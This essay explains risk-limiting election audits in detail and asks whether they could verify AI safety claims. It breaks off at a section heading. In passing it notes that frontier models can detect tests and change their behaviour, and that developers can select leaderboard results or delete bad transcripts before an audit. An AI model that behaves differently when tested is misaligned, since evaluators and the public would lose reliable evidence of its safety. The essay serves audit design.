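# Public Confidence and Actual Safety in AI Evaluations and Audits

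## Trust, trustworthiness and what an audit is for

An AI evaluation tests what a system can do or tends to do. An AI audit compares a company's claims or practices with evidence and a stated standard. Governments, business customers and ordinary users rely on the results because they cannot inspect the systems themselves. Either check can make a system safer, for instance by finding a fault that the developer then repairs, and can make people more confident that the system is safe, but neither effect guarantees the other.

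Election researchers have long distinguished a sound result from a trusted one, since a count can be right while half the country disbelieves it. In *Trust in Elections*, the political scientist Charles Stewart (2022) treats trustworthiness as a legal construct and trust as a psychological one. An election is trustworthy to the degree that a reasonable, impartial observer would agree that the declared winner really won and that officials followed the rules. Courts and election boards settle disputes on that basis. Trust is each person's own judgment, based on what they saw at the polling place and what they hear from friends, neighbours, politicians and the media. Most of that information is second-hand, and even voters who had no trouble at the polling place have not seen the count.

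The same distinction applies to AI. A developer and its system are trustworthy if they are in fact sound. Trust, or confidence, is the public's belief that they are. A pollster can measure that confidence in a week but can't learn from it whether the developer and its system are sound.

The philosopher Onora O'Neill argued in her 2009 lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?* that a good audit reveals who deserves trust and who does not, and that raising trust is not its purpose. An institution cannot produce trust directly, because the other party chooses whether to give it, and trust benefits the person who gives it only if that person has placed it well. For O'Neill, audits that encourage trust in the untrustworthy are plainly not worth having. O'Neill and Bardrick (2017), in *Trust, Trustworthiness And Transparency*, describe the aim as well-placed trust together with well-placed mistrust.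 More trust would not have helped the people in their example, the hundreds whom Bernie Madoff conned out of billions of dollars over almost two decades.

*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Pew survey in which 59% of the American public had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, as did 55% of the AI experts surveyed. On O'Neill's argument, it is premature to ask how to lower these figures before knowing whether the companies deserve more confidence. The figures also lump careful companies together with careless ones, so a person deciding whether to rely on one company's product needs evidence about that company. Such evidence is hard to get because untrustworthy companies must hide what they are for their claims to be believed. No survey method can fix that.

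O'Neill says an audit should both push the people under scrutiny to behave better, because a bad report has consequences for them, and give outsiders evidence they can use. An audit can do one and fail at the other. In O'Neill's example, medical consent forms may protect a hospital from liability while telling patients nothing they can understand. O'Neill also claimed in 2009 that public trust had fallen during decades of stricter accountability, which would suggest that stricter accountability does not restore trust. But by 2017 O'Neill described the evidence for a crisis of trust as mixed at best, with consumers' views of business mostly little changed.

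Stewart agrees that election officials should protect trustworthiness first, even while trust is under attack, but doubts that a sound system can survive indefinitely if much of the public distrusts it. Too little trust can therefore also do harm, and even a sound institution cannot ignore what people think of it.

### Four cases

An election can be sound or unsound, and trusted or distrusted. American elections include examples of all four combinations. The 2020 presidential election is an example of two, because it was sound and Democrats mostly trusted it while Republicans mostly did not. According to Stewart, its safeguards almost never failed, and Georgia confirmed its count with a risk-limiting audit, which checks randomly drawn paper ballots and has a guaranteed minimum chance of correcting a wrong outcome.

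A 2022 school board race in Ocean Township, New Jersey, produced a result that was unsound but trusted. A candidate won by 20 votes and took office almost two months later. Then news came that human error had let a voting system count some ballots twice. A hand recount put the candidate four votes behind, 3,404 to 3,408, as the candidate recalled in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023). Florida's result in the 2000 presidential election was unsound and distrusted. Poor ballot design, badly maintained equipment and shifting recount standards decided the election, and the doubts that followed were justified. Regular polling on voter confidence dates from that controversy.

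AI cases are harder to sort because there is seldom an equivalent of a hand recount to show which results were sound. In the easy case, a loan officer relies on a credit-scoring model that predicts defaults well, so the model is both sound and trusted. If a developer spends heavily on safety but cannot prove that it does, it is sound but distrusted. Papakonstantinou and colleagues liken this developer's position to the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons", in which buyers who cannot tell good products from bad ones discount every seller's claims.

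The start-up Delve, which sells AI-powered compliance software, may illustrate the two unsound cases. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) reports that an anonymous whistleblower accused Delve of fabricating evidence for SOC 2 and ISO 27001 certificates and of sending customers to audit firms that rubber-stamped the reports. These certificates concern how a company protects data, not whether an AI model is safe. According to Sherry's *The Delve Scandal*, Delve disputes the claims and attributes the similarities between its reports to standard industry templates. Technology firms began to distance themselves from Delve anyway. If the whistleblower is right, the certificates were unsound when they were trusted and are still unsound now that they are distrusted. If Delve is right, they are sound but distrusted, and a customer cannot tell from the certificate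 which account is true.

Both kinds of mismatch between trust and trustworthiness do harm. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and Goldberg, 2020) associates trust that exceeds trustworthiness with misuse of a system, and trustworthiness that exceeds trust with disuse. It also cites research in which an interface raised doctors' confidence in a tool without significantly raising their accuracy. The added confidence came from something other than how well the tool worked, even though nobody had lied or faked a report.

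### What an AI evaluation and an AI audit are

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines evaluation, verification and audit in ways that suit the most capable general-purpose AI systems and the frontier developers that build them. It defines evaluation as any activity that measures or analyses the properties of an AI model, a system or the organisation operating it. Typical results are benchmark scores, the rate at which a model refuses dangerous requests, and the findings of red teams, who try to make the model misbehave. Verification means confirming a particular claim, such as how much computing power a company used in training. In an audit, which is broader and more formal, a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to give assurance that the stated information is accurate or that the organisation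 meets a standard.

Suppose a company reports that its chatbot refuses 99% of requests for help with a cyberattack. The test behind that number is an evaluation. An auditor would want to know whether the company ran the test as described and on the model it sells, and whether 99% satisfies the company's own safety policy or anyone else's. *Independent Evaluations* (2024), from the US telecommunications agency NTIA, lists more questions, including whether the system suits the setting in which people will use it, whether the origin and quality of its training data are adequate, and whether someone inside the company who had real authority and did not work directly on the system reviewed it.

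Developers do much of this testing themselves. They have the access and expertise, but they also have a conflict of interest because they are selling the product. Outsiders may be free of that conflict, but they often see too little to judge the risk. Brundage and colleagues report that developers usually let outsiders in under one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can heavily influence the timing, the scope and what gets published. Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have also examined models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed. Those fixes would have improved trustworthiness even if the public had never heard of them.

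Company boards and some regulators may see a full audit report, while investors, insurers, business customers and the public get a summary or a headline. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) lists users, institutions that buy AI systems, regulators and the public among those who can suffer when a safety claim goes further than its evidence. Few of them can check such a claim. In a 2026 survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners, which Papakonstantinou and colleagues cite, 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices are likely to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. People in that position will take little from a long technical report beyond whether the company passed.

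Liability may give auditors their own reason to keep the answer short. In finance, an auditor can be liable for false assurance, meaning a favourable report on something unsound. One contributor to NTIA's consultation thought that, to the extent AI auditors faced the same liability, their audits should stay as close as possible to a yes-or-no question.

### Tracking, in two numbers

Public confidence tracks safety when it is high for safe developers and low for unsafe ones. If people base their confidence on an audit, it can track safety only as well as the audit separates the two groups, which depends on how likely each is to pass. If safe and unsafe developers are equally likely to pass, a pass gives no information about whether a developer is safe, however thorough the report looks.

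Suppose an industry has 1,000 developers, half of them safe and half unsafe. Real safety comes in degrees, but a clean split makes the arithmetic easier to follow. Audit regime A passes 95% of the safe developers and 80% of the unsafe ones. Regime B is stricter and passes 85% of the safe developers and 10% of the unsafe ones.

| | Safe developers that pass | Unsafe developers that pass | Chance that a developer with a pass is safe | Chance that a developer without one is safe |
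|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regime A | 475 of 500 | 400 of 500 | 475 of 875, or 54% | 25 of 125, or 20% |
| Regime B | 425 of 500 | 50 of 500 | 425 of 475, or 89% | 75 of 525, or 14% |

Before any audit, a given developer had a 50% chance of being safe. A pass under Regime A raises that only to 54%, while a pass under Regime B raises it to 89%. If the public is 90% confident that any developer that passes is safe, it overestimates the chance of safety by 1 percentage point under Regime B and by 36 points under Regime A. A poll of public confidence would not detect this difference, because it would find 90% under both regimes.

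The example also shows why O'Neill's warning about "more trust" matters in practice. Suppose the same public has 20% confidence in a developer that fails. Under Regime A, average confidence is then 86.5% for safe developers and 76% for unsafe ones, a gap of about 10 points. Under Regime B, the averages are 79.5% and 27%, a gap of more than 50 points. Across the whole industry, though, average confidence is 81% under Regime A and only 53% under Regime B, so anyone who judged the two by the trust they generate would choose Regime A. Regime B's drawback is that it fails 75 safe developers, compared with 25 under Regime A.

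If 90% of developers were safe to begin with, a pass under Regime A would mean a 91% chance of safety, and the public's 90% would be about right. But it would have been just as right with no audit. In the terms of *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023), trust can be appropriate, in that it matches trustworthiness, without being warranted, which requires that trustworthiness caused it. Jacovi and Miller propose testing for warranted trust by measuring people's trust in a system, changing how trustworthy the system really is (for example, by handicapping it), and measuring their trust again. The more their trust moves, the more of it was warranted. If a developer went from safe to unsafe, its chance of a pass would fall by 15 percentage points under Regime A and by 75 under Regime B, so the public would not have much chance of noticing except under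 Regime B.

To deserve trust, on Jacovi and Miller's account, an evaluation scheme should pass only systems that can do what they promise. In the terms used here, the probability that an unsafe developer passes should be zero. No real audit will achieve this, and the probability is unlikely to stay constant. A medical test's error rate doesn't depend on whether the patient wants a clean result, but an unsafe developer has a strong incentive to learn what the auditor looks for. Papakonstantinou and colleagues add that frontier systems are increasingly able to detect a test and adjust their behaviour.

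### Why elections are a useful comparison

Election officials face a similar problem. Because the ballot is secret, they cannot settle a dispute by publishing who voted for whom. AI developers likewise withhold model internals and details of their safeguards, and Brundage and colleagues accept that much of this secrecy is legitimate. Most people also cannot inspect the machinery. Stewart writes that voters must take on faith, among other things, the machines that record votes, the systems that hold the registration rolls and the software that adds up and reports results on election night.

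In both elections and AI, the people closest to the evidence have a stake in what the public believes, so outsiders cannot take their word for it. Candidates want the public to believe a count when they win, and some gain by attacking it when they lose. AI developers want customers to believe their systems are safe, while commercial pressure pushes them to release quickly.

Unlike AI so far, elections also have two decades of polling on confidence and a separate body of work on whether the counts were right. That record includes audits that went badly, such as the "forensic audits" that people who rejected the 2020 result pressed for in Arizona and Wisconsin. A company called Cyber Ninjas carried out the one in Arizona. Neither audit followed any standard or precedent in election administration. Stewart judges that the two audits probably deepened distrust among sceptics and did nothing to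 make the elections more trustworthy.

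## How a risk-limiting audit works

Unlike the reviews in Arizona and Wisconsin, which followed no standard, a risk-limiting audit follows rules set in advance. They cover how people choose which ballots to examine, when they may stop, and what they must do if the evidence stays weak. Philip Stark, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, published the first version in 2008 as a check on the computers that count paper ballots.

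Suppose a county's scanners have counted its paper ballots and the county has announced a winner. Officials start the audit by writing a ballot manifest, which lists the boxes of ballots and how many each one holds. In an example from Lindeman and Stark (2012), a county has 71,026 ballots in 350 batches, with 227 in the first batch and 903 in the second, so each number from 1 to 71,026 identifies one ballot.

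The next step is a random draw in public. *Risk-Limiting Audits* (Shein and Brown, 2021), a guide for election bodies around the world, describes a ceremony at which people throw dice to produce a starting number, or seed. An algorithm turns the seed into a list of ballots to check. Nobody can know the list before the dice are thrown, so nobody can limit their tampering to ballots that won't be checked.

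Auditors retrieve the sampled ballots and read them by eye, using rules of interpretation they set before the audit. They then calculate how strongly the sample supports the announced winner. If the support is strong enough, they stop and the result stands. If it isn't, they draw more ballots. If the support never becomes strong enough, they count every ballot by hand, and the hand count replaces the machine's result.

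Older audits had no such rule for stopping. Hall, Miratrix and colleagues (2009), in *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California*, found 25 states that required some kind of hand count after an election, but no law that limited the chance of certifying a wrong winner. Most of the laws had officials count a fixed share of the ballots (1% of precincts in California) and then stop, whatever they found. But requiring a full count after any disagreement would make nearly every large audit end in one, because people and scanners will almost always disagree about a few hand-made marks. New Jersey's law demanded "99% statistical power", but Hall and colleagues say its wording makes no sense to a statistician, and the state's machines at the time produced no paper to audit.

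### What the risk limit promises

Bernhard, Benaloh and colleagues (2017), in *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots*, define an audit with risk limit α by two properties:

- If the reported outcome is wrong, the audit leads to its correction with probability at least 1 − α.
- If the reported outcome is right, the audit never calls for a change.

"Outcome" here means who won. An outcome can be right even when the totals are a few votes off, as they nearly always are. It is right if a full and accurate hand count of the paper ballots would show the same winner.

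An audit can satisfy this definition without checking any ballots in some elections. Officials could count every ballot by hand with probability 1 − α and otherwise do nothing. At a risk limit of 5%, they could roll a twenty-sided die and skip the count only if it shows a 1. This would correct 95% of wrong outcomes, but when officials skipped the count, voters would have no evidence from the audit that the reported winner won. The definition therefore guarantees only how often a procedure catches errors over many elections. A good method should also spare officials most of the counting when the outcome is right and leave evidence about the particular election.

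The risk limit, α, is the maximum chance that an audit fails to correct a wrong outcome. It is often misread as the chance that the final outcome is wrong. Suppose machines get the winner wrong in 100 of 10,000 contests. With α at 5%, the audits would leave the 9,900 correct outcomes unchanged and miss at most about 5 of the wrong ones, so at most about 0.05% of all final outcomes would be wrong.

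Even the stricter of the imaginary AI audits in the previous section failed some safe developers. The election audit passes at most 5% of the wrong outcomes and overturns none of the right ones. It can do both because the county counts every ballot if the sample doesn't give strong enough evidence for the reported outcome. When that outcome is right, an unlucky sample only makes more work for the county, since the full count confirms the winner.

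### A test for two candidates

The simplest and most widely tried method is BRAVO, from Lindeman, Stark and Yates (2012), in *BRAVO*. It is a ballot-polling audit, meaning that auditors sample the paper much as a pollster samples voters and take nothing from the machines except the reported result. Let s be the reported winner's share of the votes in a two-candidate race. Blom, Stuckey and Teague (2019), in *RAIRE*, set out the steps, which for two candidates come to this:

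1. Set a running score, T, to 1.
2. Draw a ballot at random. Every ballot is eligible each time, including those already drawn.
3. If the ballot is for the reported winner, multiply T by 2s. If it is for the loser, multiply T by 2(1 − s).
4. If T has reached 1/α, stop and let the outcome stand. Otherwise draw again, or switch to a full hand count.

At a risk limit of 5%, T has to reach 20. If the reported result is 60–40, each ballot for the winner multiplies T by 1.2 and each ballot for the loser multiplies it by 0.8. Two ballots for the winner and then one for the loser would take T from 1 to 1.2, then 1.44, then 1.152. After 150 ballots that split 90–60, T would be about 20.5 and the audit would end.

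The multipliers compare the reported result with a tie. If the report is right, the next ballot is for the reported winner with probability s. In a tie, the probability is ½. The ratio of the two is 2s, and the corresponding ratio for a loser's ballot is 2(1 − s). T is the product of the ratios for the sampled ballots, so it measures how many times more likely the sample is under the reported result than under a tie. The audit uses a tie because, of all the outcomes in which the reported winner did not win, a tie is the hardest to distinguish from a real victory.

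### Why a wrong outcome seldom passes

Now suppose that the reported winner did not win. Call that candidate's true share θ, which is then ½ or less. On average, the next ballot multiplies T by

θ × 2s + (1 − θ) × 2(1 − s).

In an exact tie, this average is s + (1 − s), or 1. If the reported winner actually lost, the smaller multiplier is used more often, so the average is below 1. Since T starts at 1, its expected value never exceeds 1 in either case, however many ballots the auditors draw.

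Let p be the probability that T ever reaches 1/α, and suppose the auditors freeze T when it does. Freezing T cannot raise its expected value above 1, since a frozen T no longer changes. T is never negative and freezes at 1/α or more with probability p, so its expected value is at least p/α. Therefore p/α ≤ 1, and so p ≤ α. With α at 5%, if the reported outcome is wrong, the audit has at most a one in twenty chance of confirming it.

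*ALPHA* (Stark, 2022) derives the same bound from Ville's inequality, a theorem from 1939, and also describes T as a gambler's fortune. The gambler starts with one dollar and bets, at even odds, that each successive ballot will be for the reported winner. Each stake is a fraction 2s − 1 of the money in hand. This fraction is the reported margin, so in a 60–40 race the first bet is 20 cents. If the election was really a tie, the game is fair, and if the reported winner lost, the odds are against the gambler. Either way, the chance of ever turning one dollar into twenty is at most 1 in 20. Because the bound covers the whole game, auditors may check T after every ballot and stop as soon as it reaches 20. In an ordinary significance test, checking repeatedly like this would inflate the error rate.

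The argument holds whatever made the count wrong, because the auditors sample the paper ballots, which are the same whether the cause was a bug, a badly configured scanner or deliberate fraud.

With more than two candidates, auditors keep a separate T for each pairing of a winner and a loser, and stop only when every T has reached 1/α. If the reported outcome is wrong, at least one reported winner did not beat the loser in their pairing, and the T for that pairing stays below 1/α with probability 1 − α, so the audit continues. For ranked-choice elections, Blom and colleagues look for a set of simple claims that together imply the reported winner won, and audit those. The choice of claims can greatly change the number of ballots auditors need to draw. In one of their examples, with about 22,000 ballots, the two weakest candidates have 500 and 499 first-choice votes. Confirming which of them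 came last would take an expected 13 million draws, though the answer doesn't affect who wins. If the auditors treat the two as a single losing candidate, about 1,400 draws are enough.

### How many ballots it takes

If a reported 60–40 result is correct, the logarithm of T rises by about 0.02 per ballot on average. It must reach the logarithm of 20, about 3, so the audit should take around 150 ballots. In a 51–49 race, the multipliers are 1.02 and 0.98, the rise per ballot is only 0.0002, and the audit takes around 15,000 ballots. The full formula, which Blom and colleagues quote, adds a small correction. The table shows the full formula's results at a 5% risk limit, and the figures for an audit that compares individual ballots with the machine's records, assuming the machines made no errors.

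| Reported result | Ballot polling (BRAVO) | Single-ballot comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 60–40 | 153 | 33 |
| 55–45 | 608 | 66 |
| 52–48 | 3,768 | 165 |
| 51–49 | 15,027 | 330 |

These are averages, and an unlucky draw can make an audit much longer. When the reported outcome is right, the size of the electorate hardly affects how many ballots must be checked. Californians cast 13.7 million ballots in the 2008 presidential election, and Barack Obama's reported share was 61.1%. Lindeman and Stark calculate that about 97 ballots could have confirmed his victory there at a 10% risk limit. About 24 of them would have come from Los Angeles County, and perhaps one from the 14 smallest counties combined. Across 255 state presidential contests from 1992 to 2008, the median expected sample for BRAVO was 307 ballots. Survey experiments have tested whether voters find such small samples convincing.

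In a very close race, officials would skip the sampling and count every ballot by hand. Confirming a margin like the one first reported in Ocean Township, 20 votes out of roughly 6,800, would take nearly 700,000 draws with BRAVO.

BRAVO also wastes effort when the machines report the right winner but the wrong share, although its guarantee against wrong outcomes still holds. Suppose the reported split is 60–40 and the true split is 52–48. The gambler is then betting too much on a small advantage, so T tends to shrink, and the auditors will probably have to count every ballot to confirm a correct result. Stark devised ALPHA to fix this by adjusting the bets as the auditors examine more ballots. In some of Stark's examples, it cuts the sample by a factor of 100,000.

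Officials seldom audit one ballot at a time. Broadrick, Vora and Zagórski explain in *PROVIDENCE* (2022) that officials prefer to draw hundreds or thousands of ballots in a round, because unsealing boxes and coordinating counties take time. A larger first round also makes the sample less likely to show the loser ahead by chance, a headline that officials already dealing with misinformation would want to avoid. For a contest with a 1% margin and a 10% risk limit, a first round of 17,272 ballots gives a 90% chance of finishing the audit in that round. The Rhode Island Board of Elections used the paper's method in a 2021 audit.

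### Why comparing single ballots is cheaper

In a polling audit of a 51–49 race, about 49 of every 100 sampled ballots would count against the winner even if the scanners had counted perfectly. The auditors therefore have to detect a small lead despite random variation in the sample. If they can compare each sampled ballot with the machine's record of it, a perfect count produces no such variation, because every ballot matches its record.

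Suppose 100,000 people voted and the machines reported 51,000 to 49,000. The most damaging error is to count a vote for the loser as a vote for the winner. Each one shifts the margin by two, so it would take at least 1,000 to erase the 2,000-vote lead. If the reported winner did not actually win, the machines must therefore have misread at least one ballot in 100. A random sample of 299 ballots would then miss all the misread ones less than 5% of the time. The 330 in the table is slightly higher because its formula leaves some room for harmless errors.

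If the margin halves, a comparison audit needs twice as many ballots and a polling audit needs four times as many, because the sample grows with 1/margin for comparison and with 1/margin² for polling (Fuller, Harrison and Russell, 2026, *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests*).

A comparison audit can also tolerate some errors without a full recount. Lindeman and Stark describe a contest with 10,000 ballots in which machines reported 4,000 votes for the winner and 3,500 for the runner-up. At a 10% risk limit, checking 96 ballots is enough to confirm the outcome if none shows a discrepancy. If the machine overstated the winner's lead by one vote on one ballot, perhaps by missing a faint mark for the runner-up, the audit must check 124 ballots. If it instead gave the winner a vote that belonged to the runner-up, the number rises to 236,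 because a working scanner should almost never make that error.

Single-ballot comparison needs a smaller sample, but the voting system has to keep a record of every ballot, and auditors have to be able to find the matching paper. When voters feed their own ballots into a scanner, the ballots drop in random order to protect privacy, so finding one may mean reading through half a box. Some officials compare whole batches instead, which is far more work. For Connecticut, at a 1% margin and a 5% risk limit, Fuller and colleagues cite estimates of about 1,200 ballots for single-ballot comparison and more than 500,000 for batch comparison.

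Preparing the manifest, which lists the number of ballots in each box, may take longer than examining the sample. Officials should not take these numbers from the machines they are auditing, so they usually count the ballots in every box by hand. In Fuller and colleagues' model, this count takes 95% to 99% of the total audit time in large states at moderate margins. They propose weighing or measuring the stacks to get a rough count, then testing the machines' more precise figures against a sample of boxes. In the model, a comparison audit done this way in California at a 3% margin would take about 1/438 of the usual time.

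### Software independence and evidence-based elections

A risk-limiting audit works because the paper record exists apart from the computers. The cryptographer Ronald Rivest and the computer scientist John Wack named this property software independence. *On the notion of 'software independence' in voting systems* (Rivest, 2008) explains it by considering an attacker who can secretly replace any program in the voting system. The system is software independent if some check could always expose a change the attacker made to the winner. It is strongly software independent if officials can also correct the outcome without holding the election again.

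A touchscreen machine that stores votes only in its memory fails the test, since a recount would just print the same numbers. Systems that scan hand-marked paper ballots pass, as do some cryptographic ones.

Rivest's maxim is "Verify the election results, not the voting system". He regards proving programs of this size correct as practically impossible. Testing machines during an election is also inconclusive, because an accomplice posing as a voter could signal to malicious code whether it was being tested or used by real voters.

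Software independence makes a check possible, but somebody still has to carry it out and show the public the result. *Evidence-Based Elections* (Appel and Stark, 2020) is named after the wider principle that officials should find the true winner and also give the electorate convincing evidence that they did. It credits this principle to a 2012 paper by Stark and the computer scientist David Wagner. Meeting it generally requires an opportunity to vote for everyone eligible, paper ballots that voters have verified, proof that nobody interfered with the ballots afterwards, and a suitable audit or hand count, which is the only one of these requirements that a risk-limiting audit meets.

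The principle is close to O'Neill's view of what audits are for, and Bernhard and colleagues head their list of requirements with O'Neill's phrase "Trustworthiness before trust". In their view, nobody with a stake in the outcome should have to trust the voters, the officials or the equipment, so the evidence has to be good enough to persuade the losers.

### What the audit takes for granted

The audit treats the hand count as final, so its result is only as reliable as the paper ballots. If someone swapped a box of ballots before the draw, the auditors would confirm whatever the new ballots showed. They might even overturn a correct machine count, as Appel and Stark point out. The guarantee that an audit never changes a correct outcome holds only if "correct" means what the paper shows, which may differ from what the voters chose if the paper is unreliable.

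Election experts therefore call for a compliance audit before the sampling begins. It should establish that officials included every valid ballot exactly once and that nobody added, altered or removed any. Auditors review custody records and physical security measures, and compare the number of ballots in the manifest with the total in the results. Without convincing evidence, Lindeman and Stark write, a risk-limiting audit "might be mere theater". It would then give false assurance even though its arithmetic was correct.

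About three quarters of American voters in 2016 used voting systems that produced a paper record they could check, but Bernhard and colleagues judged in 2017 that no state had adequate rules for preserving those records and proving they had been preserved.

A sample of ballots also can't show whether the right people voted. It doesn't include eligible voters whom officials turned away or who gave up waiting in a long queue, and a ballot from someone ineligible looks like any other. Eligibility checks belong in the compliance audit and need separate records. Rivest gives the example of electronic poll books, the devices that check voters in. If they leave no paper record for each voter, nobody can independently confirm that the number of ballots matches the number of people who voted.

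### Ballots printed by machines

Experts disagree about whether paper from a ballot-marking device is good enough to audit. The voter chooses candidates on a touchscreen, the device prints a completed ballot, and a scanner counts it. Rivest classified these systems as software independent, assuming that enough voters would read the printout and notice if it was wrong. If that assumption proved false, Rivest wrote, voters might need more education.

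Appel and Stark say that the assumption that voters check their printed ballots has proved false. They cite a study of a 2018 election in Tennessee in which 47% of voters did not look at their printed ballots. The rest looked for an average of 3.9 seconds, at ballots with 18 contests. In a separate experiment, a mock election with real voters, researchers had the device that printed the ballots misprint one vote on each, and only 7% of the voters noticed.

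Suppose a hacked device changes 5% of the votes in a contest. If 7% of the affected voters notice and get a fresh ballot, 4.65% of the votes stay changed, which is enough to decide a moderately close race. About one voter in 285 complains. These voters can't prove what they touched on the screen, and few officials would cancel an election on their word.

Rivest's definition requires only that someone can detect the error, but Appel and Stark also require public evidence. They call a system contestable if it can always produce public evidence when a software fault has changed the outcome, and defensible if it can produce convincing public evidence that a correct outcome is correct. In their view, hand-marked ballots can meet both standards, given careful custody, and machine-printed ballots meet neither. The 7% comes from a single experiment, and better instructions might raise it. But Appel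 and Stark's test is better for an audit that has to persuade people who were not in the polling booth, because a private complaint doesn't persuade anyone else.

Georgia requires all in-person voters to use ballot-marking devices, according to the advocacy group Free Speech For People (2025). After the November 2026 midterms, the state hand-counted more than a million ballots across 20 contests and found a 99.98% match with the reported results, according to Focal News' *Georgia's Largest-Ever Risk-Limiting Audit Confirms 2026 Midterm Results With 99.98% Match* (2026). This is strong evidence that the scanners read the paper correctly, but it cannot show that the machine-printed ballots matched the voters' choices.

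### From three California counties to sixteen states

The first four risk-limiting audits took place in California in 2008. Marin County ran one after the February primary, and Marin, Santa Cruz and Yolo counties each ran one after the November election. Hall and colleagues, who included officials from all three counties, concluded that the methods were still too complex for routine large-scale use. A main obstacle was getting usable data out of commercial election software. BRAVO removed much of that difficulty in 2012 because it needs only the reported result and a manifest.

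Colorado conducted the first statewide risk-limiting audit in 2017, after years of planning, and Rhode Island conducted the second in June 2020, according to Verified Voting's *Risk-Limiting Audits*. Georgia audited its presidential count later that year. Appel and Stark reported that by 2020 Colorado, Nevada, Rhode Island and Virginia required such audits by statute, and California and Washington authorised them. Shein and Brown reported more than 60 American pilots by 2021. Denmark has also tried the method.

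Stark reported in 2022 that fifteen states authorised or required risk-limiting audits. *Texas launches audit of Senate race results after Democratic sweep* (Radcliffe, 2026) reports that sixteen states now use them, according to the Texas Secretary of State's office. The two counts don't measure quite the same thing, since a state can authorise an audit and never hold one. Every state conducts some kind of post-election audit, according to MIT Election Lab's *Post-election audits*, so most states still rely on other methods.

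Texas, the newest addition, launched its first mandatory audit in November. After five years of pilots, a 2021 law required the audits for statewide elections after August 31, 2026. The contests audited included the US Senate race, which the Democrat James Talarico won by about 1.19 million votes, or 12 percentage points. With a lead that size, BRAVO would need only about 420 ballots on average at a 5% risk limit. Focal News' *Colorado's Post-Election Audit Confirms 2026 Midterm Results, Secretary of State Says* (2026) reports that Colorado's audit of the same midterms found no discrepancies. Colorado's counties had until November 25 to certify their final tallies.

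An audit can correct a wrong outcome only if it takes place before the results are final. Free Speech For People's review of the 2024 election found that Michigan certified its results from the computer totals alone and audited the paper months later. By then, an audit could have shown that the wrong candidate had taken office, but it could not have changed the result, however good the sample.

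## Whether the risk-limiting method can be applied to AI safety claims

The arithmetic of a risk-limiting audit can be applied to more than votes. *RiLACS* (2021) states the guarantee for any true-or-false assertion about the ballots, such as "Alice received more votes than Bob", and *New Algorithms and Applications for Risk-Limiting Audits* (2023) extends the method to a census. An auditor could replace the assertion with a claim about an AI system and the ballots with a store of test results. The guarantee would hold only if those test results shared certain properties with paper ballots.

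Hall and colleagues say that auditors need something to check, something to check it against and an independent way to check it. The table breaks these needs into six conditions and applies them to an election and two AI claims, one about transcripts (the stored records of conversations between a model and its users) and one about everything the model will do in future.

| Condition | The reported winner won | At least 95% of 10,000 stored transcripts are safe | Fewer than one future use in a million ends in serious failure |
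|---|---|---|---|
| Definite claim | Yes | Yes, given a definition of "safe" | Yes, given a definition of "serious failure" |
| Finite set to sample | Yes, the ballots | Yes, the transcripts | No |
| Independent record | Yes, if custody was sound | Only if nobody could alter or drop transcripts unnoticed | No, future uses have left no record |
| Reliable judgment of each item | Yes, apart from a few unclear marks | Partly, since graders disagree | Partly, and a few grading errors can outnumber the failures |
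| Items unaffected by examination | Yes | Yes, the text is fixed | No, if the model can recognise a test |
| Remedy | A full hand count | Regrading all 10,000 | No full count is possible |

### The claim, the set and the record

Election law defines what counts as winning, but nobody can audit the claim "this model is safe" until someone specifies which behaviour counts as unsafe, in which uses, and how much of it is tolerable. Some AI claims are already this specific. For example, *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) tests whether a model gives men and women favourable decisions at rates no more than 5 percentage points apart.

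The developer also has to commit to the claim before anyone draws the sample. A county reports every contest, but a developer can test many versions of a model in private and publish only the best score, which will be partly due to luck. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) re-examined 394 claims that one provider's model had outscored another's on public leaderboards. The data supported only 3 of them, even without correcting for hidden versions. The data supported at most one, assuming the winner was the best of 27 versions, a number documented on a different leaderboard.

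*GateAudit* (Panda, 2026) is the most direct use of risk-limiting audits in AI so far. It uses them to find which of several AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools, passes the most tasks in a finite, fixed test suite. Running 40 agents on all 500 tasks would take 20,000 runs. Panda first gives every agent a shortened run at each task and treats the leader as the reported winner. The audit then samples full runs until the evidence supports a winner at a 5% risk limit. In a replay of logged runs by 40 real agents on software-repair tasks, about 3,300 full runs were enough.

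Panda's guarantee covers only the winner on the tasks and hardware tested. When Panda ran the same 18 tasks on two kinds of graphics processor, tiny differences in their arithmetic changed the winner. Panda also warns against treating the result as evidence about tasks outside the suite. Election auditors don't have this problem, because the ballots cast are the whole election.

A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so even a fixed list of questions may not be a fixed set of items to audit. A stored answer does not change, which makes it more like a ballot than a question is. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to a version of Meta's Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The model gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once, but it gave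 at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when it answered each one 10,000 times.

Stored answers are evidence only if the developer could not have changed them, and developers usually keep them on their own computers. A developer that deleted its 300 worst transcripts before an audit could still give the auditor a random sample of the rest. Tamper-evident logs and secure hardware might help, but the auditor would still need to know that the log included every conversation.

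Panda measured how much damage a faulty record can do. The method saves work by skipping full runs when it assumes the shortened runs have already settled their results. When Panda falsified 2% of the skipped results, the audit named the wrong winner in 31.5% of trials, far above its 5% limit. Checking a random 150 of the 1,043 skipped results beforehand exposed the problem in 94% of trials and eliminated the wrong winners. The 5% limit depends on this check, which serves the same purpose as a compliance audit in an election.

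### Judging the items and acting on the result

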